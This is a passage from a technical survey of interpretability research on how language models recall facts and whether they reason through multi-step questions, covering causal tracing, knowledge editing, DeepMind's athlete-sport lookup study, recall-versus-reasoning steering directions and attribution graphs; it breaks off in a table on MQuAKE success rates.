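In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how a fact moves through the model. For a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", they stopped the last position from attending to the subject by setting the attention scores between them to minus infinity, which makes the attention weights zero. They did this in several neighbouring layers at once, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, so that the information could not easily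 arrive through the next layer.

Blocking the last position's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words, which pose the question, lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive the question first and information about the subject later.

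By that point, the subject's hidden state contains much more information than the question requires. With the logit lens, the top tokens for "Iron Man" in GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens for a typical subject also appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. Geva and colleagues call this build-up enrichment. Cancelling the early feed-forward updates at the subject's last token reduced the share of related tokens by about 88%, while cancelling attention updates reduced it by less than 30%. The logit lens is unreliable in early layers, so it may exaggerate how steeply the share of related tokens rises, but the effect of cancelling feed-forward updates is stronger evidence.

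Attention then extracts the requested attribute. In 68.2% of prompts, the attention output at the last position had the model's answer as its top token in at least one layer, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward outputs. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's state, so attention selected it from many candidates rather than just copying the strongest one. Some attention heads also appear to store associations. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL, the weights of at least one head linked a token of the subject's name to the answer.

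A position can attend only to earlier tokens, so in "Beats Music is owned by", the hidden state at "Music" can't depend on the words "is owned by". Anything the model retrieves there would be the same whatever words followed. Likewise, if "Texas" is readable at the token "Dallas", it may be there through routine enrichment, and the model may never use it to answer a question about the state capital.

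### Exact recall, guesses and other architectures

Both studies used questions the models answered correctly, and assumed the models had recalled the facts. But a model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" either because it has stored her birthplace or because her name sounds Swedish. In the second case, it applies a rule that also works for other names. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined the 1,209 questions that Meng and colleagues had used for GPT-2 XL, and judged that 510 were likely to allow such shortcuts and that 365 concerned facts too obscure for the model to have memorised.

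One study repeated the tracing on GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models, with separate test sets for exact recall, rules of thumb, uncertain guesses and ordinary text. Only exact recall produced a clear peak in the middle feed-forward layers at the subject's last token. Guesses depended more on late layers at the end of the prompt. A mixture of recall, rules of thumb and guesses still produced the same peak, although two thirds of the examples were not exact recall. An average over many questions can therefore hide that the model answers most of them differently.

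Tracing may help distinguish lookup from the use of a general rule. A small classifier given only the tracing results identified the right test set 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. However, the examples of rules of thumb used invented people, while those of exact recall used well-known subjects, so the classifier may have learned to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. That would not help with Astrid Lindgren, because a model could either recall a fact about her or guess it from her Swedish name.

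The location also varies between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models, using 100 correctly answered questions for each. GPT and Llama models showed the usual peak in feed-forward layers. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs had a larger effect. Holding those outputs at their corrupted values changed little, so two versions of the same method gave conflicting results. A third test, which set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero, again indicated that attention mattered more.

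Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store facts mainly in early attention layers. Those layers may instead combine the tokens of the subject's name. The noise affects every subject token, so restoring the attention output at the last one could recover the name without recovering any fact about the subject.

Even for one fact, the result depends on the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that causal tracing traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" and to layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". Both prompts begin with the same words, so the clean hidden states for the name are identical. The difference must come from the random noise or from how later tokens use those states, not from the model storing the fact in two places.

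### Does tracing find the best layer to edit?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether editing works best at the layers where causal tracing locates a fact, as it should if the fact is stored there. For 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, they used ROME to insert a false answer at various layers and compared its success with the tracing effect at the same layer. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers.

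The choice of which layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. ROME worked well even for facts that tracing placed far from the edited layer.

These percentages somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. But the result does not depend on ROME alone. Across four editing methods and five versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening one, the tracing effect added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained by the choice of layer. It added the most when the edit had to produce the right answer from a subject with noise added, as in causal tracing itself.

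Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing still shows where hidden states carry a fact, while editing shows where one can override it, which may be possible at many layers. Neel Nanda, who led Google DeepMind's study of facts about athletes, similarly argues that ROME adds a new fact strong enough to override the old one. If so, a successful edit is weak evidence of where the old fact was.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found closer agreement between tracing and editing success in one of the two models it studied, both of which fill in blanks throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the two measures varied almost identically across layers, with a correlation of 0.98, but in Dream they did not. Agreement between average curves is also a weaker result than showing that tracing an individual fact helps to edit that fact, which is what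 Hase and colleagues looked for.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) gave a more substantial reply in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, arguing that tracing methods favour the components that extract a fact, because these affect the output most directly, and miss those that look it up. Using the athlete data from Google DeepMind's study, they probed two Gemma models and Llama 3 8B to find the layers where an athlete's sport becomes readable. They then fine-tuned either those layers or the ones causal tracing had selected, so that the models would give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes.

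Both kinds of edit could change the answer to the original question, but the change held up better after edits to the lookup layers. On multiple-choice questions, models with edited lookup layers gave the new answer far more often than any others. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The retraining recovered up to 63% of the original answers after edits based on causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. The choice of layers made little difference for some edits, however, such as changing the sport of all basketball players at once.

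The two studies are compatible, since Hase and colleagues mostly measured whether an edit worked immediately, while Guo and colleagues measured whether the old fact could return. The second test is better for locating a stored fact, because an edit that only hides the fact can pass the first.

### The sports of 1,500 athletes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team traced one kind of fact in much greater detail. Each prompt contained the statement that Tiger Woods plays golf, followed by a question about which sport another athlete plays. The team kept 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football for whom Pythia 2.8B gave the right sport a probability above 50%. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, because there were only three possible sports.

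The team then removed as much of the model as possible while preserving the answers. It began at the output, where one attention head in layer 16 did much of the extraction by reading the hidden state at the last token of the name and raising the score of the matching sport. The team multiplied the head's weights by the output weights for the three sports to get a linear classifier that needed no training. Replacing everything from layer 16 onwards with this classifier lowered accuracy only from 100% to 98%.

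The same classifier was about 90% accurate by layer 6, so Pythia had the sport available long before the head read it. Pythia also retrieved the sport when the prompt contained only the athlete's name, though slightly less accurately. This supports the idea that models retrieve facts about a familiar subject whether or not they are asked about it.

Attention mattered only in layers 0 and 1, which bring the tokens of the name together. The team could remove it from the later layers, along with feed-forward layer 1, at a modest cost:

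| Version of the model | Accuracy reading at layer 6 | Accuracy reading at layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Name only, no attention from layer 2 onwards | 85% | 94% |
| Also without feed-forward layer 1 | 81% | 90% |

For names of two tokens, the team could also fix the attention weights at their averages, which made the input to layer 2 the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname. Feed-forward layers 2 to 6 produced the right sport from this sum for about 86% of these athletes. A probe trained on the sum itself was right for only about 50%, where chance is 33%, so most of the retrieval must happen in those five layers. Later layers seem mainly to strengthen the result.

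### Two hypotheses about the lookup layers

The five layers have to respond to the combination of first name and surname, which even a single neuron can do. If "Michael" and "Jordan" each contribute 1 to its input and its threshold is 1, it responds only when both are present:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{Michael} + \text{Jordan} - 1)$$

One neuron for every athlete would be wasteful, so Google DeepMind considered a version in which each neuron responds to many athletes and each athlete activates many neurons. A neuron that detects both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also respond to Tim Jordan, but such errors would largely cancel out across neurons. They called this *single-step detokenization*, because each neuron would take the tokens directly as input and output all the facts the model has stored about the person.

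If this were right, the five layers could work in parallel without using each other's results. The damage from interrupting their connections, especially those starting at layer 2, is evidence against that, but it is not decisive because later layers might rely on layer 2 only to add the same fixed vector each time.

The hypothesis also predicts that the same neurons matter for every fact about a person. The team took nine facts that Pythia had learned about Michael Jordan, disabled each neuron in turn and compared the effects. The effects were almost uncorrelated between facts, except between the year he was drafted by a professional team and the year he played at the Olympics. The team concluded that the hypothesis is clearly false, based on this result and on the small share of the effect that came from neurons that themselves detect the whole name.

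The team called its alternative *hash and lookup*, after hash functions, which turn similar inputs into codes that look unrelated. Early layers would give each name such a code, and later layers would look up that code. This would explain why the layers depend on each other and why different facts need different neurons.

Probe accuracy rose fairly smoothly through the layers, which is not what a pure hash would predict. A pure hash contains no knowledge of sport, so a probe on the early layers should do no better than one on the original tokens, and accuracy should improve suddenly once lookup begins. There was a noticeable jump between layers 4 and 5, which suggests that the layers before and after it do somewhat different work. The test with swapped surnames supported some kind of hashing, but the stronger response to known names did not fit a general hash.

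The team therefore rejected the strong form, in which coding and lookup are entirely separate. A weaker form, in which early layers mostly build codes but also store some information about sports, could still be true. The experiments can hardly rule it out, because almost any result would fit it.

One neuron in layer 5 shows why the details are hard to interpret. It was more active for baseball players than for other athletes, separating the two groups with an AUROC of 0.89, and disabling it made Pythia noticeably worse at recognising baseball players. The neuron partly amplified information about baseball that earlier layers had already provided. When the team removed the directions that carried this information, it still separated the players with an AUROC of 0.83, so it was probably also retrieving some information itself. In other texts it responded to cricket, but also to "External"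 in "External Links".

### Why a lookup may have no readable steps

Google DeepMind explains the failure by arguing that a pure lookup has no further structure to find. An example is a network that has to memorise the colours of randomly coloured points. In a lookup like this, the intermediate hidden states can preserve properties of the input, such as the first name "George" when the input is a person's name, or contain a rough version of the answer that later layers improve. Everything else in them is a mixture of individual cases with no simpler description. Many inputs share the same rough answer, but the model does not derive the final answer from it.

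The team also trained small networks to map pairs of whole numbers to random labels. These networks were no easier to interpret than Pythia, even though the team knew all the training data. This supports the argument because the task contained no structure that the analysis could have missed.

But the argument applies to a single task, and a language model learns many at once. For example, an athlete's team determines the sport. A model that must produce both could store only that Michael Jordan played for the Chicago Bulls and derive basketball from the team. The team would then be an intermediate result shared by all Bulls players, and the sport would be computed. The task looks like pure memorisation when the questions are only about sports, but that doesn't show that the model memorises each athlete's sport. None of the tests described above checks whether the model derives the sport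 from the team.

The failure to explain the five layers is also only moderate evidence that they have no simpler structure, because Nanda and colleagues tested two specific hypotheses and say they can't rule out others. Methods have improved since then. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces an automated way to trace computations through individual neurons, which could reveal patterns that a search by hand missed.

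Even so, the athlete study shows that complex activity across layers is not enough to establish reasoning. Retrieving an athlete's sport takes five layers and a large number of neurons, and later layers depend on the output of earlier ones, so a researcher who saw only this activity might easily conclude that the model was working something out. Lookup is the best explanation mainly because most names reveal little about the sport. For the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model could either recall the answer or work it out, and the same measurements of depth and activity would not distinguish the two.

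## Comparing recall questions with reasoning questions layer by layer

Some researchers look for an internal sign of reasoning by giving a model two sets of questions, one that should need only recall and one that should need reasoning. They then search for layers, attention heads or directions that behave differently between the sets. But a model may answer some of the "reasoning" questions from memory. The sets also tend to differ in topic, length, format, difficulty and type of answer, and any of these differences can affect hidden states.

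### Thirty questions of each kind

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) tested five hypotheses in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*. The first three were that recall and reasoning rely on different layers, different attention heads and different neurons. The fourth was that this pattern holds across model families, and the fifth was that disabling the components for one ability leaves the other intact.

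The comparison used 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions. Some of the reasoning questions were puzzles from linguistics olympiads, in which a model has to infer the grammar of a language such as Chickasaw from a few translated sentences. Others were each paired with a recall question about the same fact. For example, one recall question asked for the capital of France, while its reasoning counterpart stated that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asked which continent Paris is in.

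Fartale and colleagues ran these questions through Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, an open model with 28 layers, and recorded its activity at the last token of each question. They measured the difference between the two sets as an effect size, Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{recall}} - \mu_{\text{reasoning}}}{\sigma_p}$$

Here the two $\mu$ are the average activity of a component on each set, and $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation within the sets. Roughly a third of the neurons in the feed-forward layers had a large effect size, above 1 in either direction. Activity differed significantly between the sets for 74% of the attention heads. In the final count, 239 heads favoured recall, 219 favoured reasoning and 125 had a mixed pattern.

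Differences this widespread are weak evidence of specialised components. If three quarters of the heads respond differently, the two sets of questions probably differ in something basic, such as their length or subject. Fartale and colleagues aimed for questions of equal length, but in their French example the reasoning version has 17 words and the recall version has 6.

The ablations are more informative, because they test whether the components matter for the answers:

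| Disabled components | Change in recall accuracy | Change in reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Those favouring recall | −15% | −2% |
| Those favouring reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| Random selection of equal size | −2% | −2% |

With 30 questions in each set, a drop of 15% is four or five questions. In the French example, the model has to retrieve the capital from its weights, but the reasoning version contains the word "Europe", so the model only has to pick it out of the text. The ablation results may therefore reflect whether the answer comes from the weights or the prompt, rather than a difference between recall and reasoning.

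The hypothesis about model families remains open. The abstract reports the same pattern in Llama 3 and Mistral models, but the paper describes experiments only on Qwen, and its conclusion lists the other two families as future work.

### A single direction for reasoning

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, made a stronger claim. They argue that one direction in hidden-state space controls whether a model reasons or recalls. To find it at layer $\ell$, they averaged the hidden states at the last token over each set of questions and subtracted one average from the other:

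$$r_\ell = \bar h_\ell^{\,R} - \bar h_\ell^{\,M}$$

The bars stand for averages over the reasoning set $R$ and the memory set $M$. The reasoning set included GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, and MGSM, its multilingual version. The memory set included PopQA and humanities questions from a Chinese exam collection. MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions, was split between the two sets using GPT-4o, which scored each question from 0 (pure recall) to 1 (pure reasoning). Questions scoring above 0.5 went into the reasoning set.

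The direction separated the two sets in all four model families tested, across subjects and in English and Chinese. Within MMLU-Pro, its rank correlation with GPT-4o's scores was 0.84 for Llama 3 8B and 0.75 for Mistral 7B.

They then steered the models by adding a multiple of the direction to the hidden states of every token:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha\, r_\ell$$

Steering used a positive $\alpha$ for reasoning questions and a negative one for memory questions. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after steering for two memory sets and two reasoning sets.

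| Model | MMLU-Pro, memory part | PopQA | MMLU-Pro, reasoning part | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 41.1 → 48.3 | 33.4 → 35.6 | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.8 → 43.6 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 19.4 → 25.0 | 19.2 → 20.1 | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 |

Most of the gains outside MMLU-Pro were small, and Hong and colleagues chose the $\alpha$ that gave the best accuracy on separate validation questions, which makes gains more likely. Tuning a random direction in the same way would show how much of the improvement comes from tuning. On MMLU-Pro, some of the gain may have come from steering the models towards stating an answer in the expected form. They were base models, not trained to follow instructions, and OLMo's accuracy before steering was close to the 10% expected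 from guessing.

Another test used 184 MMLU-Pro questions that Llama 3 had answered wrongly and whose position along the direction disagreed with GPT-4o's score. Steering towards the side that matched the score raised accuracy from 0 to 21%. Accuracy could not have fallen, since every original answer was wrong, and replacing each answer with a random other option would have made about 11% correct.

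The comparison between GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic is better controlled. GSM-Symbolic contains 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems, with different numbers and other details, so topic and format stay almost the same. Steering towards reasoning improved accuracy on both. Steering towards memory hurt accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, where it rose slightly at $\alpha = -0.05$. Hong and colleagues infer that the models had seen GSM8K in training and partly answered it from memory. That would explain the result, but the altered problems may instead be more sensitive to any disturbance, for instance because the models were less certain of the answers. Steering by equal amounts along unrelated directions could distinguish these explanations.

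### Numbers, length and the last token

GPT-4o was instructed to score questions for "reasoning" by adding 0.5 if a question contained numbers or percentages, and 0.3 for each step of calculation. One worked example in the instructions, a legal question about whether a building's owner must pay damages, was described as requiring several steps of reasoning but scored 0.35 because it belonged to the humanities. A direction that only distinguished maths from other subjects would therefore correlate well with these scores.

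In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) measured how well such surface features separate recall questions from reasoning questions. The first comparison, on the small model Qwen3 0.6B, used competition maths problems and PopQA questions. A classifier given only the length of each question separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.994. Pairing questions of nearly equal length removed the length difference but left only 20 examples. Nabi therefore drew on two maths collections and two trivia collections and matched their overall length distributions, which yielded 200 questions of each kind.

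| Classifier, on the 400 matched questions | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 64.8% | 0.66 |
| Words only | 96.0% | 0.991 |
| Best single direction in the hidden states | 99.75% | 1.00 |
| Full linear probe | 99.75% | 1.00 |

The second classifier used only the words in each question, giving more weight to rare ones, and did almost as well as classification from the hidden states. The difference-of-means direction already reached about 0.992 in the first layer, long before the model could have worked out a maths problem. Nabi concludes that a single direction separates these two groups of questions, but does not claim that it represents reasoning.

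Nabi then compared the model with a version that another developer had trained on GSM8K with reinforcement learning. A direction computed afresh for the trained model still separated the groups perfectly, but it differed from the original. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.45, and it fell to 0.17 in the middle layers. This change matters for methods that extract the direction once and keep using it throughout training. Training may have rotated the hidden states as a whole, so the change doesn't show that the model now reasons differently.

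Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, found a similar problem with the last token. They classified 24 benchmarks as mainly knowledge or mainly reasoning, then measured sparsity, the share of numbers in Qwen2.5 7B's hidden states that were close to zero, at the end of each question. Sparsity varied a great deal between benchmarks in the lowest layers.

Correcting for length barely changed the ranking of the benchmarks. But when Wang and colleagues added a line with "Answer:" to every question, so that all ended with the same token, the differences in sparsity shrank and the new ranking correlated at only 0.37 with the old one. Sparsity had mostly reflected how the questions ended. It did not differ significantly between knowledge and reasoning benchmarks before or after the change.

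Linear probes trained to predict the correct option before the model began to answer were more successful. They did well on SciQ, a set of science questions, and on the biomedical set BioMixQA, but stayed close to the baseline on the reasoning sets LogiQA and MathQA for Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. Giving both groups of questions the same instructions did not remove the gap.

Difficulty could explain this contrast. If a model can solve a MathQA problem only by writing out the steps, its activations don't contain the answer before it starts writing, whereas they may already contain the answer to a SciQ question. The division between the groups is also less clear in Qwen2.5 7B, whose best probe beat the baseline by 0.69 on SciQ but by only 0.22 on BioMixQA, barely more than the 0.18 on LogiQA. A fairer comparison would include only questions that the model answers correctly without written steps.

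A further experiment shows why we can't infer from a benchmark's label how a model answers its questions. Wang and colleagues replaced the correct option with "none of the above", which should make little difference to a model that works out the answer first. On SciQ, accuracy dropped sharply in every model tested. On MathQA, most models lost far more accuracy than when "none of the above" was an extra wrong option. The models seem to rely partly on recognising the correct option, even in maths problems, although a bias against choosing "none of the above" could also explain the drops.

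### Matching the questions

Testing the direction on more datasets helps only if the other differences between recall and reasoning questions change too. Hong and colleagues' direction transferred between English and Chinese, but GSM8K and MGSM both consist of maths problems. A harder test would move the numbers from the reasoning questions to the recall questions. The recall questions could ask for the atomic number of iron or the year of a battle, and the reasoning questions could ask who is tallest if Anna is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carla. If a direction learned from maths and trivia still classified these questions correctly, numbers could not explain the result.

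A more direct approach is to keep the same questions and change how the model can answer them. For example, researchers can ask the trivia questions in TriviaQA with or without the relevant Wikipedia page. The model can read the answer from the page if it is in the prompt, but otherwise has to rely on its weights. The topic and answer stay the same, though adding the page makes the prompt much longer.

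Researchers can also sort questions of one type by how a particular model appears to answer them, as Saynova and colleagues did with fact-completion prompts. They treated an answer as a guess if it was among the model's top three predictions for fewer than five rewordings of the prompt. They counted an answer as exact recall only if it was correct and stable, was about a well-known subject, and showed no sign of a shortcut.

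Besides tracing, they blocked the last position's attention to the subject in GPT-2 XL. This lowered the answer's probability by up to 80% for exact recall and about 40% for guesses. Both groups used the same sentence templates and real subjects from the same collection, so the format can't explain the difference, but the subjects' fame or the model's confidence still could.

Changing the instructions is riskier. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared the same layers when a model answered quickly and when it reasoned at length. The lower layers remained similar and the higher ones diverged, which the paper interprets as knowledge retrieval in lower layers and reasoning in higher ones. But any two prompts that share most of their words will tend to produce similar states in the lower layers and diverging states higher up, as attention spreads the effect of the words that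 differ, so an instruction to answer in French might well produce the same pattern.

### Impairment in both directions

Suppose that disabling some component halves a model's accuracy on maths but leaves trivia intact. The component may serve reasoning, or maths may be more fragile, so that almost any damage would affect it first. A *double dissociation*, in which one intervention impairs maths but spares trivia and another does the reverse, rules out the second explanation. Fartale and colleagues' ablations show this pattern, but they used few questions, and the question sets were poorly matched.

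Random ablations are a necessary control, as *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates. The study disabled between 8 and 64 attention heads that seemed to have particular roles in logic problems, then compared the effect with that of disabling heads without such roles. Disabling the selected heads reduced accuracy far more in Qwen3 models, but in Mistral accuracy fell sharply in both cases, so the drop there did not show that the selected heads had a special function.

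In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) split the weights of feed-forward layers into components and estimated how sharply the model's average prediction error would rise if each one changed. Components that many different texts use affect this average much more than components that only a few texts use. The researchers removed the low-impact components from three layers of OLMo 2 7B, expecting to remove mostly memorised material.

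| Task | Share of original accuracy retained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source | 74–86% |
| Maths | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

This fits the idea that lookup relies on components with narrow uses, while computed answers rely on steps that serve many inputs. The gap between questions with and without a source text shows that the edit affects retrieval from the weights more than the ability to answer factual questions.

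Maths performance, however, fell more than factual recall. In one GSM8K problem, the edited model wrote the same correct steps as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised arithmetic facts, or that exact calculation relies on components used for little else. In either case, a "reasoning" set of maths problems tests at least two abilities, setting up the problem and doing the arithmetic, which the same damage affects very differently. Hong and colleagues' reasoning set consisted largely of such problems.

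The edit impairs recall and largely spares logic, but no matching edit does the reverse, so this is only half of a double dissociation. Part of the pattern could therefore arise because recall is more fragile than logic. Rare facts were more fragile than common ones. Accuracy fell by 78% on companies' chief executives but barely changed on countries' largest cities.

The best example of the full design comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They used 46 tasks in four domains and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Every question had a near-identical partner with a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Comparing partners removes most differences in topic, length and format, because both have the same ones. Han and colleagues estimated the importance of each neuron as

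$$\left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's activity on each question and the derivative measures how strongly the preference between the two answers depends on it. They selected the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, replaced their activity with that from the partner question, and measured accuracy on all the other tasks.

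| Domain of the disabled neurons | Average drop on other tasks in the domain | Average drop on other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 |

Damage in each domain was largely confined to that domain, so general fragility can't explain the results. Vocabulary alone is also an unlikely explanation, because GPT-2, which could not solve the reasoning tasks, showed the division between language and the other domains but not the divisions between kinds of reasoning. Answer type is harder to rule out, since many of the formal tasks end in a number and may share neurons that help produce numbers.

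None of the four domains was factual recall, so the study did not test the distinction between recall and reasoning. A similar experiment could add several kinds of factual question, each paired with a version that changes only the subject, such as "Lyon" for "Madrid". But even a clean double dissociation would not show that an answer was computed. A model with one table for athletes' sports and another for countries' capitals could lose either without losing the other, although both are lookups.

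### "Early layers recall, late layers reason"

Fartale and colleagues summarise their results as showing recall in early and middle layers and reasoning in deeper ones, but their own list of specialised layers fits this poorly. The layers that consistently favoured reasoning were 1, 2 and 18, while those that favoured recall ranged from 3 to 25.

A difference in a layer's average activity between recall and reasoning questions doesn't show that the layer specialises in either. Suppose that ten of 30 reasoning questions contain long numbers, which raise the activity in layer 20 by 6 units, and that the other 20 produce the same activity as recall questions. The average for reasoning questions is then 2 units higher, even though two thirds of them show no difference. The other ten may differ only because the layer processes numbers.

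Removing layers gives causal evidence, but the effects need to be compared between tasks. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that removing middle and deep layers caused sharp drops on GSM8K. A GSM8K solution is a long text in which one wrong number can make the final answer wrong, and it includes arithmetic, which was fragile in Merullo and colleagues' experiment. The same damage might matter less for a one-word factual answer, even if both tasks depend on those layers to a similar degree.

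Other results contradict a strict division by depth. Merullo and colleagues found that removing components from layers 23 to 25 of a 32-layer model impaired factual recall far more than logic. Han and colleagues found that all four domains relied most on the same middle and late layers, but on different neurons within them. Only the neurons for language were also common in early layers.

Recall can also occur in later layers when a model reasons. In the two-step answer about Dallas, the lookup from Texas to Austin has to follow the one from Dallas to Texas, and a longer chain would involve lookups throughout the model.

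Comparing sets of recall and reasoning questions can therefore show that a model's hidden states differ between the two groups. If damaging some components mainly impairs recall and damaging others mainly impairs reasoning, it can also show that the groups depend on partly different components. Neither result shows how the model answered a particular question. If the Dallas question fell on the "reasoning" side of Hong and colleagues' direction, its hidden state would resemble those of maths problems more than those of trivia, but the model could still have gone straight from Dallas to Austin.

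## Finding and swapping intermediate results in multi-step answers

To find out how a model answered a particular question, an experimenter has to find the intermediate result in that run, replace it, and see whether the answer changes as predicted. Several 2026 studies ran all or part of this test.

### Tracing one answer through an attribution graph

An *attribution graph* is a map of how a model arrived at one answer. Its nodes are small units of the model, such as single neurons, each at one token position. Its edges show how much each unit contributed to later ones. Dividing up credit in a nonlinear network is difficult, so researchers work with a simplified copy that behaves the same way on the input in question. Arora and colleagues, for example, hold the attention weights and a few other quantities at the values they had for that input. The rest is close to linear, so a neuron's contribution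 to the output score $m$ is its activity $v(x)$ times the slope of the score:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(v) = v(x)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v(x)}$$

A neuron with an activity of 3 and a slope of 0.2 contributes 0.6. Replacing $m$ with the activity of a later neuron gives the weight of an edge. Since the attention weights are fixed, the graph shows what information attention moved, but not why the model attended to a particular token.

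Arora and colleagues traced the Dallas question through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, following a 2025 study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues. They found 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the output score. From these they picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "Dallas", "Texas", "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match the categories Lindsey and colleagues found in a different model, using features from specially trained networks instead of neurons.

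Some of the labels are imprecise. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". The better evidence is that multiplying a whole group's activity by some factor changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When Arora and colleagues suppressed the two "Texas" neurons, Llama still named a state capital, but of a different state.

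That is what the two-step route predicts. A direct association between Dallas and Austin that bypassed these neurons would have survived. However, the experimenters chose the factor for each group from a range that included negative values. A negative factor pushes the model away from Texas as well as removing it, which might make Austin less likely even in a model that had never used Texas to reach the answer.

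Rescaling one "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions tested. This shows more clearly that the state was available to Llama than that Llama had used it to find the capital. A model that only linked cities to capitals would not obviously answer "Texas", but one that also associated Dallas with Texas might.

Sorting the nodes of one attribution graph by hand can take an hour or two. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) used GPT-5 mini to sort them instead. The graphs came from a small model, Gemma 2 2B, answering 100 questions about capitals. The intermediate result was a US state in half the questions and a country in the other half. The nodes were features from transcoders, which are networks that imitate a feed-forward layer using many features, only a few of which are active at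 a time. GPT-5 mini described each feature from texts that activated it, then grouped the descriptions. In 97 of the 100 graphs, one of the groups represented the correct state or country. In two others the features were present but GPT-5 mini's grouping missed them, and in one they were absent.

GPT-5 mini was also given the question while grouping, and its instructions used Dallas and Texas as an example, so the prompt indicated what to look for. But it could only group features that were already in the graph, and Patel and colleagues checked the groups by intervening. Setting the intermediate group to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling it raised that probability. This held even for questions that Gemma had originally got wrong, so in those cases Gemma had apparently found the state or country but made too little use of it.

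### Questions that allow a shortcut

Questions about capitals are convenient tests because the intermediate result is obvious, but they are also likely to have shortcuts. A stricter test uses questions whose starting point and answer seldom appear together in text. Pan and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues that used Patchscopes to compare shortcut-prone questions with others. A representation of the intermediate entity appeared in the models' hidden states when they reasoned through the steps, but not when the questions were shortcut-prone. Removing the shortcuts cut the models' performance by nearly a factor of three.

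The size of that drop suggests that ordinary multi-step benchmarks greatly overstate how often models work through the steps. Questions about things that are rarely mentioned together may also involve more obscure facts, so the drop is not a direct estimate of how many answers come from lookup. The missing representation is weaker evidence than the drop, because a failed Patchscope often reveals little about what a state contains.

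The same problem appears in knowledge editing. If researchers edit a model so that it gives Houston as the capital of Texas, its answer to "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" should also change to Houston, provided the model answers by first identifying Texas. Pan and colleagues cite research which found that when such answers fail to change, the cause is often neurons that link the first entity directly to the last. Liu and colleagues cite research in which models still answered some multi-step questions correctly after researchers removed the models' knowledge of the first step.

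Even a model that knows every single fact often fails to combine them. Liu and colleagues sorted questions from MQuAKE, a benchmark with chains of two to four facts, by whether the model could answer each fact separately. Their counts give the following success rates on the full question when the model knew all the facts in it:

| Number of steps | GPT-J 6B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
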